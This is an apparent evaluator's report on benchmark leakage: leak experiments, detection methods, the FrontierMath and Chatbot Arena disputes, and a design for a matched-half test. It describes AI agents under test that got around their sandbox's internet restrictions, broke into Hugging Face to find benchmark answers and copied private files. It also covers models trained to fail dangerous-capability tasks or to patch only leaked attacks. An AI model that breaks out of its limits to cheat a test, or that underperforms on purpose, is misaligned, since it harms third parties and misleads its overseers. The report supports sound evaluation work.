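Rewriting the questions after a leak doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of twenty ways to update a test, in which no method that kept the meaning protected significantly better across all the tests than leaving the questions alone. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), an experiment on such repairs, heavy deliberate contamination raised accuracy by about 2 to 79 points. The weak protection from rewriting seems to contradict the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models lost all the benefit of the leak when the wording changed. The most likely reason is model size, since a model that can't do mathematics at all can only recite answers, while a more capable one can recognise the problem under new wording.

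### Forgetting and late leaks

Further training on fresh text weakens the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues leaked questions to a small model during one early stretch of training, then continued with clean text. After training on five times the amount suggested by a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on unseen ones. Most recent developers exceed that rule of thumb many times over. With OLMo-7B, an older open model, four copies of the leaked questions raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Some of the memory stayed when the researchers recycled the same 100 million tokens of clean text instead of using new text.

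The timing of a leak matters for the same reason. In the *Hubble* experiments, models with 1 billion parameters retained nothing from material leaked in the first quarter of training, but retained material leaked in the last quarter better than the same material spread over the whole run. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh text weakened the effect of a leak. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems raised the test loss of heavily contaminated models, apparently by overwriting the memorised material.

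These experiments suggest that if an evaluator's prompts accidentally got from a developer's logs into a very large training set, once and without answers, the effect on the score would probably be too small to notice. Trask and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues' results as a reason to hide prompts from model owners. The results support that argument better for deliberate training than for accidents, because the large jumps in score came from training on many copies with full solutions.

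But a leak's effect on scores can return after it seems to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained four open models with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell back to about the level of the clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on legitimate practice problems, after which the contaminated versions were ahead again, mostly by 2 to 4 points.

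The researchers tried two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked answers. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes sixteen answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct and well-formatted ones, and training makes such answers more likely. Fine-tuning gave the contaminated models back an advantage only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also gave them a smaller lead on related tests that had not leaked, so part of its effect may be real learning. But the gaps are small. GSM8K has roughly 1,300 questions, so the margin of error on each difference is between 3 and 4 points by the paper's own method, and any one difference could be chance. Nearly all of them favour the contaminated models, which is better evidence than any single result.

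Leaks during fine-tuning have a larger effect than earlier leaks, because little training follows to weaken it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six tests, about 3,700 items in all. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those tests, and the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. On one mathematics test, the contaminated version beat a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples. A developer that obtained a government's questions shortly before release could still fine-tune on them.

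Kocyigit and Yildirim kept leaked tasks out of the reinforcement learning data, so their experiment does not show what happens when a developer uses those tasks for reinforcement learning. This would be a natural way to cheat on hacking challenges, since each comes with a target system to practise on and an automatic check for success.

### When a leak makes a model look safer

An inflated score on a test of dangerous skills makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A refusal test can make the model look safer than it is if the developer patches only the attacks it has seen, and the same formula gives the size of the error. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 attack prompts on a model and gets harmful answers to 30% of them. Half the prompts leak, and the developer trains the model until only 2% of the leaked ones work. If the training has no effect on the other half, the measured rate falls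 by 0.5 × 28 = 14 points, to 16%, while new attacks of the same kind still succeed 30% of the time. If all 200 leak, the measured rate is 2%. A developer could also train its model to fail the hacking tasks it recognised.

Training a model on the leaked prompts may not always make it refuse new ones, and if it doesn't, the low rate is misleading. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recounts that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used the term "mismatched generalization" for the tendency of safety training to carry over to unfamiliar inputs less well than a model's abilities do. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compared several kinds of safety training and found that some worked well on prompts like those in the training data but much worse on others.

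*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the largest measured gap. It tested guard models, which are separate models that screen prompts for harmful requests, on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy but scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. The new prompts were only a tenth of the total, so if the overall figure pools all the prompts, the gap would lower it by less than 6 points. However, nobody planted a leak, and the new prompts presented harmful requests as professional work, whereas the public ones were openly harmful. Some of the gap, perhaps most of it, may reflect harder prompts.

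A limited search found no experiment that deliberately leaked part of a refusal test and then compared a model's scores on the leaked prompts with its scores on equally hard unseen ones. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly split a private set of attacks, train a model to refuse one half, and test it on the other, adding harmless requests in the same style to catch a model that refuses everything. An evaluator that tells a developer about 25 successful attacks and withholds 15 is running a small version of this experiment. But 15 is a small sample, and even if all of them fail on the repaired model, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

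### Larger models and agent tasks

Most of these experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, so it isn't clear how the results carry over to frontier models. If a model of any size already solves 95% of a test, a leak can add at most 5 percentage points. For the strongest models, leaks therefore matter mainly on the hardest tasks, which are often the ones a safety evaluator cares about most.

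Unlike an evaluator looking at a surprising score, the researchers also knew exactly what had leaked and how often. A 5-point jump could mean that accuracy rose by 10 points on half the test or by 50 points on a tenth of it, and the two cases need different fixes.

Agent tasks are the biggest gap in this evidence. A capture-the-flag attempt can run to hundreds of commands, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results on long solutions suggest that a model would struggle to recite one from memory. But the flag itself is short, and if it is the same on every run and the grader checks nothing else, a model that remembers it can submit it without breaking into anything. Creating a new flag for each run easily prevents this, but it doesn't help if the model remembers where the weakness is, which may take only a sentence to state and be the hardest part of the task to work out. Agents with web access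 can also find answers while the test is running, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that surveys that count only leaks into training data miss this route. Audits reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) have already found an agent stating hidden test requirements that nobody had given it.

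## Signs of leaked tests in released models

Someone examining a released model usually doesn't know what the developer trained it on, so they have to look for traces of the test in the model's behavior. Researchers developed the five common methods for doing this mainly for public tests, and some of them would reveal a secret test.

### How to look for a leak

Anyone who has the training text can search it for the test. A program cuts each question into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and looks for the same runs in the training text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a question suspicious if matching runs of eight cover more than 80% of it. Developers often use this search to clean their own data. Outside evaluators generally can't run it, because developers of closed models don't publish their training text. If an evaluator asked the developer to run it,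 the evaluator would have to hand over the questions. The search also misses reworded questions, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) warns that translation can hide a leak.

The second method measures how surprising the model finds the test's wording. A language model tends to give higher probabilities to the tokens of text it has trained on. The usual measure is perplexity:

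PPL = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 20 if it gives each a probability of one in twenty. A low perplexity proves little by itself because simple text is also easy to predict, so the examiner needs to compare it with the perplexity of similar text that the model can't have seen. The examiner also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide.

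The completion method needs only the model's replies. The examiner shows the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether the model continues it word for word. According to *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), this can miss a leak because some closed models have filters that stop them from repeating training text, and because training on a test can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorised nearly all of it.

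A twin test is a new test of the same kind and difficulty as the original. If a model does much better on the original, information about that test probably influenced its training. This method works on any model that will answer questions, but good twins take a lot of work to write. An easier variant compares the model's results on questions published before its training ended with its results on questions published afterwards.

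The last method requires a test's authors to put a canary string, a unique marker that is often a long random code, in their files in advance. Honest developers can search for the marker and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model produces the marker when outsiders ask for it, the model has almost certainly trained on something containing it. But the marker protects only the files it is in. It is lost when someone copies a question without the rest of the file, an evaluator's API prompts wouldn't normally include it, and anyone cheating on purpose would delete it.

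Several of these checks expose an evaluator's secret questions. A completion check on a closed model sends the developer part of each question, and a twin test sends it two whole tests. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can run every check except the text search on its own machines.

### Two early studies of school mathematics

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tried perplexity and completion on 31 models of the time. They used GSM8K and MATH, which both come in two parts: practice problems, which developers may train on, and test problems, which they should not. The procedure had four steps:

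1. ChatGPT wrote three reworded versions of each part.
2. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the original wording and the new wording.
3. They calculated the drop between the two as a percentage of the original figure. For example, a model that correctly predicts 38.47% of five-token runs in the original and 21.52% in the reworded version has a drop of 44%.
4. They subtracted the drop on the test problems from the drop on the practice problems. A large positive result suggests that the model trained on the practice problems.

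Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' study as strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models, but that figure mostly concerns practice problems. Signs of leaked test problems were rarer. The clearest came from Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model. Xu and colleagues picked five places in each problem and asked the model to predict the next five tokens at each. Qwen-1.8B was right at all five places in 223 of the GSM8K practice problems they sampled, 67 of the MATH practice problems, and 25 of the 3,000 MATH test problems, or less than 1%.

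The study also shows that the completion check can easily miss a real leak. The developers of another model, Aquila2, had accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test. The check didn't flag it because the model kept writing "The answer is" where the original file has four hash marks. Somebody had presumably reformatted the text before training. The subtraction in step 4 can also miss a leak, since a model trained equally on both parts can get the same result as one trained on neither.

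Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead built a new test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K. People at the data company Scale AI wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed. After further checks, and after the team removed some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, 1,205 remained.

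Much of the work went into showing that the two tests were equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from sets that also held four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Another fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in fifteen minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two models too old to have been trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

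Some newer models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. The leading models of the day, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that strong models can do school arithmetic whether or not they have seen the questions. That is plausible, but it makes the result less reassuring, because the best models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K and a leak could hardly have raised them.

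The two studies differ on Mistral. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between practice and test problems for Mistral-7B and treated that as a sign of minimal leakage, while the twin test suggests that the Mistral family had an advantage on GSM8K. The practice and test problems may both have leaked. Or neither may have, since a developer can also gain an advantage by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. Zhang and colleagues suggest both of these explanations for their outliers. One of their most overfitted models assigned a fairly low probability to GSM8K's wording. The Llemma models, whose published training text contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability but gained no visible advantage. Across all the models, the correlation between this probability and the gap in scores was only 0.36.

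Low surprise looks no more dependable in later work. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tests detection methods on more realistic cases, including a version of the open model OLMo 2 tuned to follow instructions, and medical and Polish-language models. It identifies two causes of failure, distribution shift and scale. In distribution shift, the comparison text differs from the test in style or subject, so the level of surprise differs between them for reasons unrelated to a leak. Scale matters because a test makes up a tiny part of a modern model's training text. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) also cites evidence that such signals may become much less informative at the scale of full pretraining.

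### What developers collect through ordinary use

Researchers have sent developers many test questions just by using their models. Balloccu and colleagues collected 255 papers to study this over ChatGPT's first year. In 212 of them, researchers had run OpenAI's models in a relevant way, and in 90 of those they had used the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there but, at least from March 2023, not on what they sent through the API. The work in those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets were exposed almost completely.

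These figures count the data OpenAI could have used, but they don't show that it trained on any of it or that any score rose as a result. Most of the papers predate the API's release, and use of the website fell quickly once researchers had an alternative. Two details still matter to a government evaluator. Some of the datasets had never been published, so OpenAI may have been the only organisation besides their creators to have a copy. Even a careful developer would find it hard to identify and remove questions that arrive inside a prompt, surrounded by instructions and sometimes reworded.

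*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines a test that developers were meant to see. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. The study looked at about two million of these contests and 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, which gave them good access to data but also an interest in the outcome.

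"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some developers enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google and Amazon were also among the heaviest users of this option. Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. Cohere entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. With that margin, the best score among 27 equally good versions would on average be roughly 20 points too high.

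A developer with a stolen test could do the same thing privately. It could run twenty versions of a model on the test and release the best one, without training on any of the questions. The model would have memorised none of them, so checks for text overlap, perplexity, completion and canary strings would not detect the leak. Only a twin test could show the advantage, which might be too small to notice.

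Singh and colleagues also examined who received the users' prompts. A developer that serves its model through its own API can record every prompt the site sends to it. A developer whose model runs on someone else's machines could often get only published data, or request 20% of the data involving its models. By their estimate, Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word.

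To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% of it. A language model then compared each version's replies to 500 Arena prompts with those of a fixed rival model. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. Their scores on the academic exam MMLU were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain seems specific to Arena. The researchers think developers are probably using their Arena data, but have no direct evidence of it. The evidence that developers can collect the prompts is firmer, and it matters for AISI because its tests of closed models give developers the same access.

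### Current models and the benchmarks that failed in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of programming skill, partly because of contamination (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The test has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each, the model gets a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

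The first clue came from badly written tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the setting. Tasks that nobody can pass without inside information are quite good for detecting leaks, so an evaluator could deliberately include a few.

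OpenAI then automated the completion method. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the correct repair and the hidden tests, and had it question a target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judging model rated how much the target revealed. When the target revealed a lot, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced repairs or details of the task text. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

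This is much better evidence about recent commercial models than the 2024 studies provide, but OpenAI published striking examples rather than a contamination rate for each model, and the evidence doesn't show how much the scores rose. The tasks also had problems besides contamination. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

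OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning method found fewer and milder signs of leakage and no model could recite a whole repair. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it. OpenAI withdrew it because of the faulty tasks, not because of a leak.

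Secrecy may also extend a test's useful life less than its supporters hope. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests and found that nearly half no longer separated the best models well. Tests put together by experts held up better, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. These results don't measure leaks, since a test can also stop separating the best models because models have improved. They do suggest that an evaluator should save some of its budget for writing good questions rather than spend it all on secrecy.

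The case closest to a developer running its tester's cloud came in July 2026. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 after acquiring Cursor, which makes programming software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI trained the model alongside Cursor. Cursor also has its own programming test, CursorBench, so the test's owner and the model's developer belonged to the same group. In a footnote to its announcement, Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally got into the training data and given Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. It said the size of the effect was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models. The advantage could have come from test material or just from familiarity with the code. Cursor deserves credit for disclosing this, but an outsider would have had trouble discovering it from the score.

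### Why these methods rarely identify the route

A model that recites a test question has very probably trained on a copy of it, but the recital doesn't show where the copy came from. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose code and release notes are widely available online, so a model could recite a repair even if its developer never used the benchmark. If a question was never public, the copy could only have come through the API, the host, the evaluator's own staff and contractors, or someone who broke in. Sometimes the developer had permission to see the questions, as with the FrontierMath mathematics test, and the dispute is over what the developer did with them.

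Dates can rule out some routes. If a model's training ended before the evaluator first sent a question through the API, the API can't be the source. An evaluator could also put a different canary string in each stored copy of the test. If a model then recited the string from the cloud copy, that would suggest the leak came from that copy. This could trace an accidental leak, such as a backup that ends up in a training set, but a thief could remove the string in seconds.

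A clean result is hard to interpret too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that every detection method can only find leaks that have already happened, so a test that is clean today may be in tomorrow's training data. It recommends that auditors record what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and how often it raises false alarms. For a government test, the record should also list every place the questions have been, because no analysis of the model can reconstruct that afterwards.

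### A test with two matched halves

An evaluator that wants to know about its host can build the route into the test. The idea is to store two equivalent sets of questions in different places and see whether the model does better on one of them:

1. Write 200 pairs of questions on a machine with no link to the host. Match each pair for format and difficulty, and check the match with human volunteers and with open-weight models running on that machine.
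2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which question goes to the tied host. The other stays elsewhere, on a machine that no AI developer or part-owner controls.
3. Give the same staff access to both halves under the same rules, and leave them in place while the developer trains its next model.
4. Send neither half through any API until the developer has fixed the version for testing.
5. Ask all 400 questions in mixed order in one short session, and compare the two scores.

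Step 4 matters because a developer that had already received the questions through its API could have trained on both halves, which would hide any leak through the host. Because of the coin tosses, any remaining difference in difficulty between the halves is due to chance, and the standard error below allows for it.

Suppose the model gets 70% of the hosted questions right and 60% of the others. The standard error of the difference is

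√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = √0.00225 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 10-point gap is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If there were no leak, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3 or 4 times in 100. That is enough to justify an investigation, but not to accuse anyone.

Smaller leaks would usually go unnoticed. The next table assumes that the model would score 60% without a leak and answers 95% of the leaked questions correctly, and that the evaluator flags a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The expected gap comes from the inflation formula for partial leaks.

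| Hosted questions that leaked, out of 200 | Expected gap, points | Chance of raising the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | about 11% |
| 50 | 8.8 | about 45% |
| 75 | 13.1 | about 80% |
| 100 | 17.5 | about 97% |

So the design would probably catch wholesale copying followed by heavy training, but it would miss the theft of twenty questions about nine times out of ten. It would also miss most accidental leaks, which often moved scores by only a few points in the controlled experiments. The evaluator would need roughly 4,000 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, far more than most safety tests contain.

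Good matching helps somewhat, because the evaluator can ignore the pairs where the model gets both questions right or both wrong and count only the rest. If the 10-point gap consists of 40 pairs where the model got only the hosted question right and 20 where it got only the other right, the result is (40 − 20) / √60, or about 2.6 standard errors. But the more alike two questions are, the more training on one will improve a model's score on the other, as happened with the MuSR stories. The two questions in a pair should be equally hard without sharing a solution, which will take skill to arrange for hacking challenges.

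A gap in scores would suggest that the files leaked from storage on the tied host, but not necessarily through the host's staff. A careless colleague, or an intruder with a researcher's stolen password, could also have copied them. Testing an unrelated developer's model in the same week would help, because a similar gap there would suggest that the coin tosses had produced halves of uneven difficulty. The lack of a gap wouldn't clear the host, which could have read the draft findings or the elicitation transcripts without affecting the score on these questions.

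The same design works for refusal tests, but with the sign reversed. If attacks stored on the tied host succeed less often than their twins, the developer may have patched the ones it saw. For both kinds of test, the evaluator can run the comparison only once with each developer, because step 5 sends all 400 questions through the API. The comparison still adds little work for an evaluator that already planned to ask 400 questions. An evaluator that repeats it on ten clean models with fresh questions should expect about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and should set a stricter threshold before it starts.

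## Incidents in which test material was exposed

A model's answers rarely show how a test was exposed, but the route is documented in a few cases between 2024 and 2026. In the best-known case, the developer had paid for the test.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or type them into online editors such as Overleaf. The post's author believes most of the mathematicians assumed that only Epoch would run the test.

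OpenAI could read most of Epoch's test material. On 20 December 2024, the company announced o3, which scored just over 25% on the test, compared with less than 2% for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day but did not explain its terms until a month later, after a LessWrong post.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including a rival developer that doubted its own score.

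Epoch also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before the November launch but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

The limits on OpenAI were much looser than the rules for the mathematicians. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Besiroglu described a "verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further and said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. One commenter found this plausible because OpenAI had received the problems very soon before it announced o3.

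Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could still have used the problems to choose between trial versions of a model. The agreement, as Besiroglu described it, doesn't prohibit this, and McAleese's statement covers only two models. One of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to the agreement.

OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, so nobody outside the company could verify the score at the time. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished a hold-out set and run its own test. Epoch's later results differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it used an older version of the test with 180 problems instead of 290.

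The hold-out set has since become the main safeguard. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 questions in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, and the solutions to 237 of them. In the harder Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 questions and their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20 completely. Two earlier Epoch AI posts, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, allow the same comparison for older models.

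| Model | Part of the test | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems it holds. They did 10 points better on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but worse in Tier 4, and Epoch says that neither difference is statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro. With only 53 solutions held out, the standard error is about 7.5 points, so a gap would have to reach roughly 15 points to be significant. These figures are decent evidence against wholesale memorisation, but they don't rule out a modest advantage. The comparison also assumes that both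 groups of problems are equally hard, and the Tier 4 scores suggest that the held-out ones may be easier.

Each test run makes the held-out questions a little less secret. When GPT-5.2 Pro's API runs kept timing out, Epoch tested the model by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent the text of the 20 withheld questions to OpenAI's servers. The answer to a private question can also already be published elsewhere. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about.

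Secrecy may also have let errors go unnoticed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Few outsiders could have spotted them earlier, because few had seen the problems.

The dispute now matters less for Tier 4 scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the revised tier, presumably by solving 40 of its 41 private problems. The model must have solved nearly all the held-out problems too, so OpenAI's access to the other solutions can't have added much. In late 2024, the same access left the public unable to tell what a surprising score meant. The mathematicians couldn't have prevented that by being more careful, because the contract gave OpenAI the problems.

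### AISI's search of its own platform

In 2026, AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search for faults in a copy of its research platform. It found a five-step route to other users' data that required no action by the victim. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The project cost less than £1,000 in model fees.

The exercise itself exposed no real data. AISI doesn't say how long the flaws had been on its live platform before it fixed them, or whether anyone had exploited them.

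The copy had the same monitoring as the live platform, but a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. If AISI had relied on the basic system alone, a month without alerts would have been very weak evidence that nobody had read its tests.

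AISI may have exposed information about its defences when it used a commercial coding agent to look for flaws in the platform's private source code. Unless the model behind the agent ran on machines AISI controlled, the model's developer received the code, which describes some of the defences around tests of that developer's models. The code may not have contained any test questions, and finding the flaws was probably worth the risk. An evaluator could instead run an open-weight model on its own hardware, though the search would be weaker.

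AISI plans to repeat the exercise, though fixing flaws of this kind does nothing to keep out the host itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face stores public and private AI models and datasets for the people who make them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes it as 898 tasks by researchers at four academic institutions, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helping to run it on their models. OpenAI was running it on its own machines, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The benchmark's maintainers had no part in that run, according to the Hugging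 Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

The agents were supposed to have no open internet access, but they got around the restriction, inferred that Hugging Face might store material about the benchmark, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face also concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

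The account of what the agents took grew over several weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the company was still checking customers' data. The company's later summary identified five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 adds that agents downloaded two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. One agent put an encrypted copy of the smaller file in a public dataset, and another copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. The breach may therefore have exposed private material to the public as well as to OpenAI.

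It is less clear how many working answers the agents got. OpenAI's July statement says they obtained test solutions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that on 30 July Hugging Face replaced a firmer statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections to the benchmarks. Dubach also warns that the five datasets are only the customer content the agents reached. They also reached an internal database, credentials and some source code.

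OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had done this. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It connected the breach to its test only on 20 July. Its monitoring had flagged suspicious activity by agents in an ExploitGym run as early as 27 June, but on-call staff had advised that the run didn't need to stop. So a developer can hold someone else's private test files without realising it, and could in good faith assure an evaluator that it has none.

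Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage, along with models derived from it.

Finding every copy of the material may be harder. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. They could also share files there, so test material may have spread to logs and caches across OpenAI's research systems. Canary strings in the original files would make copies easier to find.

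Hugging Face's investigation is a useful example for an evaluator that suspects a leak. The company first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An evaluator that sent its logs to a commercial model could give the leaked questions to a developer again.

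OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. Those scores don't suggest that either model knew most of the answers, but either may have known some. OpenAI also built a new test from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026, because it was concerned that models had been exposed to older ones. Astra scored 100% on the existing ExploitBench test and 39% on the new one, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The gap may only mean that the new tasks are harder, and OpenAI's stated concern was about historical vulnerabilities, not the stolen files. But new questions are a good remedy for both kinds of exposure, because nobody has to work out what leaked.

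In this case the developer's models broke into the host, which complicates the advice to move tests away from a host with ties to the developer. A small independent company has less reason than Amazon or Google to read an evaluator's files, but it may be easier to break into, and the models that evaluators test can now attempt such a break-in.

### Stolen files from a data supplier

Test material can also leak from the companies that help write it. Nolan (April 2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a major breach. Mercor supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attack came through LiteLLM, a tool that lets software call models from many companies.

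The blogger ajing (2026) puts the claimed theft at four terabytes, including evaluation rubrics that Mercor had produced for six large AI companies. This is weak evidence because ajing relied on press and security reports and did not see the files. The Next Web (2026) reported more cautiously that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients select data and train models. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects with Mercor.

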